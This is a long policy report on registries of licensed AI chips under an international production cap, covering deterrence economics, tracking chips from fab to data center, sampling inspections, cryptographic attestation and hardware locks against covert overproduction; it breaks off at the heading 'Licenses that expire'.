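# Registries of licensed AI chips and the resale value of undeclared ones

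## Why would lowering the price of undeclared chips deter a fab from making them?

A registry of licensed AI chips would be an official record of every AI chip that factories lawfully make, with its owner and location. Several proposals for international agreements on AI include such a registry, mostly so that inspectors can find the chips. It could also make unregistered chips harder to sell. If data centers may run only registered chips, and buyers lose something when inspectors find any others, a factory that secretly makes extra chips will have fewer customers and will have to charge them less. The idea applies where governments limit how many chips factories may make, since that limit creates the temptation to make more.

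### How an AI chip reaches the market

An AI chip, or accelerator, such as Nvidia's B200, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, that inspectors could easily tell such chips from phone processors, even though the two share some production steps. An AI chip has a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

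Nvidia designs most AI chips and pays others to make them. A fab, or chip factory, turns the design into a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. For advanced designs, the fab nearly always belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company with about 90 percent of the market. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only ASML builds. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that the dies are finished about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before. Server makers put the chips on boards and into racks, and cables and switches link them into clusters. Relatively few customers buy them. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the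 world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### What a production cap would change

A production cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips fabs may make in a period. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a governing council could set a global cap each year. The cap would be high enough to replace aging chips and allow modest growth, but too low for any country to build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes national quotas and manufacturing licenses, modeled on the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that only these two include production caps, while seven include a registry of chip locations.

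Under a cap, a licensed chip is one that a fab makes within the limit and enters in the registry. Covert overproduction means making chips above the cap and hiding them from inspectors. These undeclared chips compute as well as licensed ones but have no valid registry entry.

As of December 2026 there is no capped market for AI chips and no global registry, so nobody can look up what an undeclared chip sells for. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty is missing. An answer has to come from treaty drafts, engineering proposals, the economics of law enforcement, other goods that owners already have to register, and the smuggling of Nvidia chips past US export controls. The smuggling is the closest thing to a test, but it is imperfect because the controls create scarcity for some buyers and leave the rest of the market open.

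A cap would push chip prices further above the cost of production, because supply would be fixed while demand kept growing, and buyers who wanted more than the cap allowed would bid against each other. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) already shows a smaller version of this, without a treaty. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three HBM makers have effectively sold out, the shortage will probably last through 2027, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected higher prices from a related scheme, a public reserve that would buy up chips to slow AI progress.

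The gap between cost and price is wide even now. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, Epoch AI estimates in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The cost figure leaves out research and software, but that hardly matters here because a fab that copies a finished design pays for neither.

### The cheater's choice

Suppose a fab makes Q undeclared chips at a cost of c each and sells them at a price P. Its gain is Q(P − c). Let p be the probability that inspectors catch it and F the penalty it then suffers. Cheating does not pay when the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

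pF > Q(P − c)

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, set out the standard condition for deterrence: the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from the violation. The condition assumes that a fab is neutral about risk, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion weighs the same as the certain loss of $1 billion. If a fab gains $1.43 billion from 50,000 undeclared B200s at $35,000 each, and the chance of detection is one in ten, only a penalty above $14.3 billion will deter it.

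The condition also assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, though real enforcement might be harsher. In the drug-trade model in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006), the police confiscate the goods of any smuggler they catch, and the smuggler also pays a fine. If inspectors likewise seized the chips before the fab sold them, the condition would become pF > Q[(1 − p)P − c]. The necessary penalty in the example would drop from $14.3 billion to $12.55 billion, and the difference is what the 50,000 chips would have sold for. The simpler formula therefore understates deterrence somewhat. It is still safer to use, since inspectors may well find the chips only after the fab has sold them and moved the money, in which case the buyer bears the loss from seizure.

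Policy can change three terms in the formula once the chips exist. Inspections raise p, fines and sanctions raise F, and a registry mainly lowers P. (A registry may also raise p a little, if inspectors can trace an undeclared chip in a data center back to the fab.) In the example, each $1,000 cut in the price lowers the necessary penalty by $500 million. If the chance of detection were one in two, the same cut would lower the penalty by only $100 million. A lower price therefore reduces the necessary penalty most, in dollars, where inspection is weakest.

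A registry lowers P by reducing what some buyers will pay. Becker and colleagues treat the full price of an illegal good as its money price plus T, the punishment and inconvenience a user expects. A lawful buyer, meaning one who can obtain licensed chips and has something to lose by breaking the rules, will pay no more for an undeclared chip than the price of a licensed one minus T. T would mainly be the buyer penalty: fines, seizure of the chips, and loss of future access to licensed chips. An excluded buyer, who cannot obtain licensed chips or whom the penalties cannot reach, does not subtract T. P stays high to the extent that excluded buyers can buy up the supply.

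The drug model has to be changed to fit chips, because it assumes that competition among many suppliers keeps the seller's price at cost. Under that assumption, a higher T reduces the quantity people buy but not the seller's price. Covert chip fabs would have few or no competitors, so they would charge what buyers were willing to pay, and T would come out of their margin.

### Why heavier fines and more inspections may not be enough

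Economists might object that there is no need to bother with P if F can always be raised. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the cheapest way to deter crime is to set the fine as high as possible and spend less on detection.

F has a ceiling, which in theory is the offender's entire wealth (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991, *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*). For TSMC, one of the most valuable companies in Asia, wealth would probably not be the limit. But the governments that would have to punish TSMC depend on it for almost all their advanced chips, and closing its fabs would also hurt all its customers, so a threat to close them is not very believable. Al Ramiah and colleagues list milder sanctions, such as fines, suspension of the production license, and a blacklist that cuts the offender off from machines and design software. A cap on chips makes the license worth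 more, because licensed chips sell at scarcity prices, so the threat of losing it grows along with the temptation to make undeclared chips. Which grows faster depends on how much lawful business the fab has.

Another weakness of a fixed penalty is that once a fab has made enough undeclared chips to incur it, making another thousand increases its gain but not F. The extra chips may leave more traces, though, and so raise p. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this as the problem of marginal deterrence. The usual remedy is a penalty that rises with the harm, but this stops working once the penalty reaches its ceiling. A lower price still reduces the gain from every additional chip.

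Inspectors may not be able to tell whether a fab is making undeclared chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections to check that a fab makes no more than its maximum number of chips, or only authorized designs. But inspectors can't work out how many good dies a fab made just by counting wafers, the silicon discs on which dies are printed. Epoch AI's cost model for the B200 uses a range of 40 to 70 percent for the share of dies that work, and 65 to 95 percent for the share of packages that survive assembly. A dishonest fab could therefore report good dies as scrap, and an honest one could have unusually high losses in some months. If inspectors treat even small excess losses as suspicious, they will accuse honest fabs, but they will miss cheats if they set the threshold high. False accusations weaken deterrence too, because a firm that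 may be punished anyway has less reason to obey.

Heavier enforcement against sellers also tends to raise the price P. In the model of Becker and colleagues, suppliers who escape punishment then earn more than before. If several fabs were tempted to cheat and inspections frightened off most of them, the rest could charge more because fewer undeclared chips would be available. Penalties on buyers lower what the seller receives, which is the best argument for adding them to a system that already has inspectors and fines.

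### Who might cheat, and what they would still need

A fab could run extra wafers of a customer's design without telling the customer. It has the equipment and the design files, and it could earn more per chip by selling the extra chips itself than it does by making them for the designer, who now keeps most of the difference between a chip's cost and its price. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC receives roughly $2,000 for the dies and packaging of a B200, a small fraction of the finished chip's price.

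A die, however, is not yet a product the fab can sell. A fab acting alone would need HBM, which at $2,900 makes up nearly half the cost of a B200, and the three suppliers have none to spare. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Inspectors could therefore miss extra wafers among the many that become phone and PC processors, but missing memory stacks would leave some customer's order short. TSMC does its own packaging, so no outside company would see that step. The fab would then need boards, servers and networking equipment, and the designer's firmware and drivers. If the registry checks each chip's device identity, a secret key inside the chip that is harder to copy than a printed serial number, the fab would need a valid key as well. In the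 formula, control over these parts raises c and holds down Q.

A fab and a designer acting together would have the software and perhaps the keys, depending on who issues them. They would also have a way to sell the chips, since most revenue from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, comes from boards and trays that Epoch AI describes as going to server makers. They would still have to find memory and either recruit the server makers or deceive them. They would have the most to lose of any conspirators, because two companies would be risking a lucrative licensed business, more employees would know, and each undeclared chip would compete with their own licensed ones.

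A state-backed fab with its own chip design needs no foreign designer and can write its own software, and its government may obstruct inspectors and shield it from fines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider well-resourced states the main threat to any AI agreement. China has the beginnings of a domestic supply chain, though memory is a difficulty there too. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, before new US export controls effectively closed that market. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold for some years. The more likely danger is hidden output from a known fab.

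A lower resale price would also do the least to deter a state that wants the chips for its own data centers, because it does not have to sell them. For such a state, P is the value of using the chips, which penalties on foreign buyers do not reduce.

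## How would a registry follow a chip from the fab to the data center?

A lawful buyer will pay less for an undeclared chip only if inspectors can tell it from a licensed one, so someone has to track every licensed chip and compare the registry's entries with what is in the data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares tracking chips from fabrication to destruction with nuclear material accountancy, and rates it feasible in the near term. Nuclear inspectors check a plant's recorded stock of uranium or plutonium against what they measure on site, and the operator has to explain any difference. Finished chips are easier to count than powders and liquids, but chips are harder to track earlier in production, when they are still patterns on a wafer or bare dies and part of the output is scrap.

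### From wafer to finished chip

Counting starts when a blank wafer enters the fab's production line. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a supply registry in which fabs would report their output to an international oversight body, which would check the reports against fab logs, customs records and purchase data. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, would add continuous video of the key machines. His method for verifying limits on AI training depends on a directory of who owns each chip. He counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometers or finer, the level that efficient AI chips need, so one monitoring body could cover them all.

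Fab logs come from the company under suspicion, so inspectors also need an outside count, which the suppliers of blank wafers could provide. But even an exact wafer count doesn't show how many dies work. Epoch AI gives a range of 40 to 70 percent, so a fab that prints 100,000 dies for the B200 would get between 40,000 and 70,000 good ones. Each B200 uses two dies, so the fab could hide 15,000 chips within that range. Test records can narrow it. Fabs test dies electrically before cutting up the wafer, and inspectors who saw the raw results, rather than just a monthly total, would know how many passed.

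Packaging allows a tighter check because it adds a part made by another company. A B200 has eight stacks of HBM. If the three memory makers report every stack they ship to the packaging plant, inspectors can divide the total by eight to find the largest number of chips the plant could have assembled.

A plant can also defeat this check by overstating its scrap. Suppose it takes in 800,000 memory stacks, enough for 100,000 chips. It registers 80,000 chips and reports that the other 20,000 failed in assembly, which is well within Epoch AI's range for such losses. If only 10,000 actually failed, the plant has 10,000 working chips to sell in secret, and the memory records still balance. Inspectors can catch this only by asking to see the 20,000 rejects. A registry meant to enforce a cap therefore has to require the plant to keep its scrap until inspectors have counted it and watched it being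 destroyed.

Scher and colleagues come close to this in their draft treaty. Broken and defective AI chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. Monitoring would cover memory, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly, but the draft leaves the methods to a later annex, so it doesn't set out a procedure for reconciling the counts. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which track chip production. Only three include inspections at fabs, and neither of the two that cap production does. One reason may be that the designers were thinking of secret fabs rather than extra output from known ones. Sastry and colleagues, for example, describe untraced "ghost chips" as the product of a secret fab.

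Shavit relies on custody to track wafers and dies between plants. They travel under seal or guard, and the company that last held them is responsible for any that go missing. This works best when the sender and receiver are different companies, because the receiver then has no reason to sign for dies that never arrived. TSMC, which does its own packaging, would be signing for its own goods, so the main outside check would be the memory makers' shipping records.

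A chip needs its registry number by the time it passes its final test. Sastry and colleagues suggest adding a unique physical identifier during production. Shavit notes that makers often already burn in a serial number, which an inspector can read both on the chip and electronically. Under a cap, the registry's operator could issue only as many numbers as the cap allows, so an extra chip would have either no number or a copy of another chip's. How hard a number is to copy depends on whether it is tied to a secret key inside the chip. If the fab marked each die earlier, when it passed its first test, inspectors could also follow individual dies through packaging instead of only comparing totals.

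### From first sale to destruction

The seller and buyer can each report the first sale, so any mismatch shows up immediately. Sastry and colleagues propose that producers, sellers and resellers all report transfers. The draft treaty is stricter and would require a government to notify the technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer, domestic or foreign, and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the move, and for an export both governments would agree on the route and confirm receipt. The technical body would normally approve sales between member states and reject sales to non-members.

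Chips are easy to lose in transit. To address this, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) would legally allow data-center chips only at production plants, data centers, storage sites, and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. If a chip left one of these sites and didn't reach another in time, that would itself be a violation, and nobody would have to prove where the chip went.

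The data center reports the chip when it arrives. Scher and Thiergart propose that operators register which chips they own and where they keep them, and update the entry with the new owner and location after a sale. Under the draft treaty, governments collect this information and submit a register that gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Governments must renew the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors independently count the chips in the racks and compare them with the register. Between visits, cameras inside and joint checks at the exits, which Scher and Thiergart borrow from the START missile treaties, keep the count valid.

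A registry's records are most likely to become outdated when chips are resold. Neither side of an illicit sale will report it, so the registry will still list the chip under the seller. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would ask an owner to produce particular chips by serial number, which an owner who had secretly sold them could not do.

Repairs complicate tracking because faulty chips and their replacements keep moving between data centers and workshops. Read literally, the draft treaty's 14-day notice requirement would apply to every chip sent out for repair, since it exempts only safety or security emergencies. Operators would probably keep registered spares on site. A looser rule would be risky because repair shops hold dead chips whose valid numbers would be useful to anyone with unregistered working chips. Scher and colleagues list the repair trade among the black-market channels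 that governments should watch.

Under the draft, when an owner retires a chip, inspectors must oversee its destruction by an approved method and file a certificate, and nobody may salvage or resell the parts without permission. The rule on parts matters a good deal for a cap, because memory salvaged from old boards would be a supply of HBM that doesn't appear in the memory makers' current sales. Shavit adds that if an owner reports a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the monitoring body should investigate.

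### Who would keep the records, and which chips would count

Most of these designs are international, but *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, by the research group Convergence Analysis (2024), examines a national one. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, would register high-end AI chips when companies make them and record later transfers. Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market for such chips, so BIS would need the cooperation of only two or three companies to register chips at manufacture. Most other designers rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. A rule that began at the first sale would miss those chips, which is a good reason to begin at the fab.

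| Design | Who keeps the records | Which chips count | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | Data-center chips for AI | Chips that individuals own, as long as they are a small share |
| Sastry and colleagues | An international registry, operator left open | New cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers | Possibly some chip types or small volumes |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips | Nothing: a blanket rule |
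| Scher and Thiergart | A central regulator | Chips that meet the US export-control definition | In a companion registry of data centers, sites under 1 megawatt (about 1,000 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An international oversight body | The output of fabs | No size of holding, since it counts production |
| Scher and colleagues | The treaty's technical body, from governments' registers | AI chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Smaller holdings |

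An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an older AI chip than the B200. In the draft treaty, a cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to complete a training run of the size the treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that start oversight at higher thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, sets the threshold at 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s.

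Scher and colleagues chose these lines to prevent dangerous training, and the lines work less well for a registry meant to spoil a resale market. A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100. One standard server with eight B200s is already over the 16-H100 line, but a buyer could keep six or seven without appearing in any register. A fab with 50,000 undeclared B200s could in principle sell them all to 7,000 or 8,000 such buyers. The draft forbids owners to pool or network exempt chips or to rotate them among sites, and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. It does not require all such chips to be registered, because Scher and colleagues expect few loose ones to remain once governments have cataloged the clusters. That may be right about old chips, but under a cap, small buyers would be the obvious outlet for new undeclared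 ones. Selling to thousands of strangers would be slow, though, and any of them might reveal the sale.

A better arrangement is to register every chip and exempt small owners only from inspections. Aarne and Petrie argue for something close to this in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They would set a fairly low threshold for registration, because a registry costs little to run and governments may later want to extend oversight to smaller holdings.

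### What random inspections can find

Inspectors cannot check every chip in a data center that holds 100,000 of them, but a sample will do. If a share f of the chips at a site is undeclared and an inspector checks k chips at random, the chance that every one of them is licensed is (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one undeclared chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of a site's chips are undeclared, an inspector who checks 300 chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared chip. That chance is about the same whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. It rises slightly, to 97 percent, at a site with only 1,000 chips, because the sample is a large part of the whole. The share of chips that are undeclared matters much more than the size of the site. If only one chip in 1,000 is undeclared, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same 95 percent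 chance.

The formula applies when inspectors pick chips from the racks. Shavit's inspectors instead pick serial numbers from the directory. That is the right way to discover that an owner has sold a chip, but it can never find an undeclared chip, which has no entry in the directory. To look for covert production, inspectors have to choose rack positions at random and look up the chips they find there. They also need access to the whole building, because an operator who can close off one room can make f zero everywhere else.

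Shavit estimated that inspecting 232,000 chips a year would be enough to catch a large illegal training run anywhere in the world, with 90 percent probability and within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. He assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, and in his formula the number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock, so it would be about twice as high now. Registry inspectors would have a simpler job, because they would look up serial numbers rather than search chips for traces of forbidden training. Pilz and Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Checking 300 chips a year at each would take between 100 and 400 inspectors at Shavit's pace. Many of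 those data centers hold no AI chips, though companies have built more data centers since the estimate.

Spreading undeclared chips thinly would not help a cheat much against inspections on that scale. If 50,000 of them were spread evenly among some 20 million licensed chips, about one chip in 400 would be undeclared, and inspectors who made 100,000 checks would still find about 250 of them.

Sampling cannot catch chips at an undeclared site, however large k is, because inspectors draw their sample only from the buildings on the list. Someone has to find the site first. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the whole facility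 fits in a 12-meter container. A classifier they cite found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. The 50,000 undeclared B200s would fit into about a dozen sites just under 10 megawatts, and an operator who worked to hide them could perhaps use fewer, larger sites.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centers. Their argument works for a licensed chip that someone diverts, because the diversion leaves a gap in the records at a known place and time. An undeclared chip leaves no gap after the factory because it was never in the records. If it is headed to a hidden site, only the registry's counts of dies, memory and rejects could reveal it. Inspections of declared sites are meant to make undeclared chips a bad purchase for companies whose data centers are too large to hide.

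### Enrolling the chips already in use

A registry would start with millions of chips that nobody tracked when they were new. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI often counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may be lower. Fabs have also made more since then. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

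Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reach most chips fairly easily, because chipmakers have sales records, export controls already require many owners to keep their own, and a few multinational companies own the great majority of the chips. Scher and colleagues would begin with the largest sites. On the first day, governments would place monitors at every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Clusters above 1,000 would follow by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, while those between 16 and 100 could take two years. The treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them, which looks optimistic given the drafters' own schedule. Governments would check owners' declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. To encourage small owners to come forward, they could buy chips outright, or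 offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to a monitored site and used them remotely.

Owners of smuggled chips will hide them if declaring them leads to a fine, and the registry will then begin with a large undeclared stock. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. An amnesty would remove the reason to hide them, but while it lasted the registry would accept chips with poor paperwork, and a fab with extra chips to sell could have a friendly company declare them as old stock. An extra 50,000 chips would be hard to notice among a million of uncertain history.

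The registry could close most of this gap by accepting an old chip only if its serial number appears in the designer's shipping records from before the agreement. This rule would still admit a smuggled H100, because Nvidia originally sold it, but would exclude a chip that a fab had made without the designer's knowledge. The rule fails if the designer is complicit and has added false shipments to its records, so inspectors would want copies of those records before the negotiators announce a cutoff date. Inspectors could also reject any chip model that went into production after the cutoff.

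Governments would have to convince buyers that the amnesty was the last, because expecting another would raise the price of undeclared chips, which the registry is meant to lower. If a licensed chip sells for $35,000 and buyers see a one-in-four chance of another amnesty soon, that chance could be worth up to $8,750 to someone who buys an undeclared chip and stores it.

### Objections and replies

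Sastry and colleagues say that governments should address privacy before they set up a registry, and suggest limiting it to types or quantities of chips that private individuals seldom own. The draft treaty sets such a limit at 16 H100s. MIRI, where the treaty's drafters work, says in its *Summary* (2026) that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit excludes most household and personal use. It protects people with gaming computers better than small companies or university laboratories, which may own a server or two and would have to report them. Registering every chip would suit a production cap better and close the small-buyer outlet for undeclared chips, but it would give up some of this protection.

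Companies will also worry about commercial secrets. A register shows how much computing power each AI company has and when it is about to get more, which its rivals would like to know. Inspectors inside a data center might learn even more. Shavit suggests that owners could remove the storage drives from the selected servers and take the servers to a neutral site. This would work for checking particular chips from the directory, but not for finding undeclared chips, because inspectors would need to choose from the racks themselves. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, and would show international inspectors samples of the sales records instead of the whole set. Fabs would also want to protect their test and scrap records, which would expose overproduction but also reveal how well their manufacturing process works.

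A complete register of data centers would give an enemy or saboteur a list of targets. It would add little risk for the largest sites, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are and many of the locations are public. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex. But they favor gathering chips in known places partly because other countries could then disable them if a government broke the treaty. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to keep some of its chips off the register. Scher and Thiergart mention a milder option for the future, in which chips remotely report only their general location.

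People who design registries mostly play down the administrative burden. Shavit argues that data-center operators, who buy most of these chips, are quite capable of tracking them and reporting transfers. That seems fair for a yearly inventory, but requiring approval two weeks before every move would burden operators much more. The agency in charge may limit a registry more than the companies do. Convergence Analysis described BIS in 2024 as severely underfunded, and noted that a president could order it to set up a registry but would normally need Congress to fund the registry.

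The same group expected resistance from US allies. The United States requires American firms to report certain transfers, but it had no precedent for requiring reports when one foreign company sells to another. To do so, it would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which it claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused. Allies would probably object to the reach of American power and to the surveillance. Shavit's consortium avoids this by relying on countries' consent, as arms-control inspections do, though countries can withdraw that consent. The draft treaty gives the technical body's work a more international footing, but its executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Third countries that object to reporting their chips to the United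 States might also object to reporting them to a body controlled by the United States and China.

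## Could undeclared chips be passed off as licensed ones?

An undeclared chip that inspectors mistake for a licensed one is worth as much as a licensed one. Fines and seizures lower what a lawful buyer will pay only if someone has a real chance of recognizing the chip as undeclared. Suppose a buyer would lose $1 million for each undeclared chip that inspectors recognize. A one in 1,000 chance of recognition would lower the price of a $35,000 chip by about $1,000. At one in 20, the expected loss would be $50,000, which is more than the chip is worth, so no sensible lawful buyer would take it even for free.

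A registry also creates a market in false identities, which are worth more when the registry works better. If licensed chips sell for $35,000 and undeclared ones for $10,000, a convincing registry entry adds $25,000 to the value of an undeclared chip. A forger or a corrupt official who could supply 1,000 entries would have $25 million to share with the seller.

### Serial numbers and secret keys

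Anyone who can read the serial number printed on a licensed chip's package can copy it onto an undeclared chip. A number stored inside the chip is harder for a buyer to change, but the fab that makes the chip can store any number in it.

Copied numbers would badly weaken random inspections. Without them, 100,000 checks would find about 250 of 50,000 undeclared chips spread among 20 million licensed ones. But suppose each undeclared chip has a copy of a valid number, and the inspectors ask only whether the number is valid. They would then discover a copy only if they happened to check both chips that share the number. The expected number of such pairs is

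50,000 × (100,000 / 20,000,000)² ≈ 1

Each registry entry lists the chip's site, so inspectors can spot a copied number at any other site. At the listed site, they would count more chips than the registry shows. A cheat would therefore prefer to use the number of a chip that has broken down without anyone reporting it.

Long before anyone proposed a cap on AI chips, chip designers worried that fabs would secretly make extra chips. In *Hardware Metering* (2001), Farinaz Koushanfar and Gang Qu proposed making every chip of a design slightly different, so that two identical chips would prove the fab had cheated. Their method has the same limitation as the calculation above, since the designer has to get hold of both copies.

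A device identity is much harder to copy. The chip signs messages with a secret key that never leaves it, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. It isn't feasible to work out the secret key from the public one, so reading the public key from a chip isn't enough to copy its identity.

### How attestation works

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines remote attestation as a way for a device to prove its state to a distant party without revealing more than necessary. For a registry, the main thing to prove is which chip it is. The procedure would go roughly like this:

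1. At the final test, the chip generates a secret key, or the test equipment writes one into it. The matching public key goes to whoever issues identities.
2. The issuer signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular registry number.
3. Later, a checker sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before. The checker could be an inspector, a buyer or an automatic server.
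4. The chip signs the random number with its secret key and returns the signature along with the certificate. A recording of an earlier reply would be useless, because the number is new each time.
5. The checker verifies both signatures and looks up the chip in the registry to see whether it has an entry, whether it is still in service, and where it should be.
6. If one identity turns up in two places, or at the wrong site, the registry's software raises an alarm.

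Looking a chip up in the registry matters even if its certificate seems perfect. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could certify any number of chips, but none of them would have a registry entry.

IAPS gives mobile phones as an example of attestation. Every phone has an identification number, the IMEI, and networks can refuse a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. A chip registry would have to be stricter. An IMEI is only a number, not a secret key, and networks admit any phone that is not on the list, whereas a data center would have to refuse any chip that is not in the registry.

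An undeclared chip with no identity would never fail a remote check, because its owner would not connect it to the checking server. An inspector therefore has to go to the rack, send a challenge to each chip in the sample, and count any chip that doesn't respond as a failure. Attestation lets the inspector check a chip without trusting its label. It also lets honest buyers test a chip before they pay, which makes them harder to fool.

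A well-equipped laboratory might extract a chip's secret key, but one stolen key would be of limited use because every chip it was copied into would have the same identity. A design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole chip generation would be much worse. Security researchers have found serious flaws in the attestation of ordinary server processors, so a registry's designers should expect some in AI chips and keep counting chips by hand as well.

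### Who should issue the identities?

If the fab both creates the keys and signs the certificates, it can give an undeclared chip a valid identity, which makes the scheme useless against the fab, its intended target. If the chip designer signs the certificates instead, the fab cannot produce a valid identity alone, but it still could by working with the designer.

The registry's operator could sign the certificates instead, and stop when their number reaches the cap. The two companies would then need an accomplice inside the registry. Requiring signatures from both the designer and the registry would be safer still, because a cheat would have to corrupt or rob both.

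Having chips generate their own secret keys also helps, because then nobody at the fab has a copy. Undeclared chips of the same design would generate keys too, but nobody would sign certificates for those keys. If a state-backed fab had its own chip design, the registry's members would first have to agree to certify that design, and then agree on who watches the final tests.

A genuine certificate does not show who is behind an order. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Even a perfect count of TSMC's output would not have revealed this, because the front companies hid the real customer. The registry would have to verify its owners' identities separately from its chips.

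### Chips that stay locked until someone activates them

A chip without a valid identity still computes, so an excluded buyer may want it. Active hardware metering aims to make extra chips useless to everyone by keeping each chip locked until the designer activates it.

The best-known design comes from Jarrod Roy, Farinaz Koushanfar and Igor Markov, in *EPIC: Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits* (2008). The designer adds logic gates to the circuit, which computes correctly only when these gates receive the right key. Each chip generates its own pair of keys when it first powers up. The fab sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the unlocking key so that only that chip can read it. The fab can print as many chips as it likes, but it must ask the designer to activate each one, so the designer can count the activations. The inventors estimate that the scheme has almost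 no effect on speed or power use.

*COMA* (2019) notes that some of these schemes activate a chip once, while others let the designer lock and unlock it remotely. It criticizes earlier schemes because a given chip's key never changes, and proposes a key that changes and is not stored on the chip. Testing is another difficulty, because a fab that has the unlocking keys so that it can test its dies can also unlock extra chips. FORTIS, an earlier scheme that *COMA* describes, lets the fab run structural tests with trial values before activation.

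*ICtoken* (2024) combines a lock with a registry. The design owner enrolls each chip, and later entries record each new owner and the chip's assembly onto a circuit board. If a fab makes extra chips, the design owner will not enroll them, so nobody can sell them under the original brand. If someone enrolls them under a different brand, the lock still stops them from working.

Engineers have been breaking and repairing such locks for years. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017), for example, presented a new attack and a defense against it. Even a secure lock only stops a fab that acts without the designer. A complicit designer would activate the extra chips, and a state-backed fab would leave the lock out of its own design. The registry could hold the activation keys for foreign designers, but those designers would need the registry's cooperation for every chip they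 sold.

If a fab acts alone, though, a lock could lower the price of undeclared chips more than any penalty on buyers, because even a buyer who doesn't fear fines won't pay much for a chip that doesn't run.

### Licenses that expire

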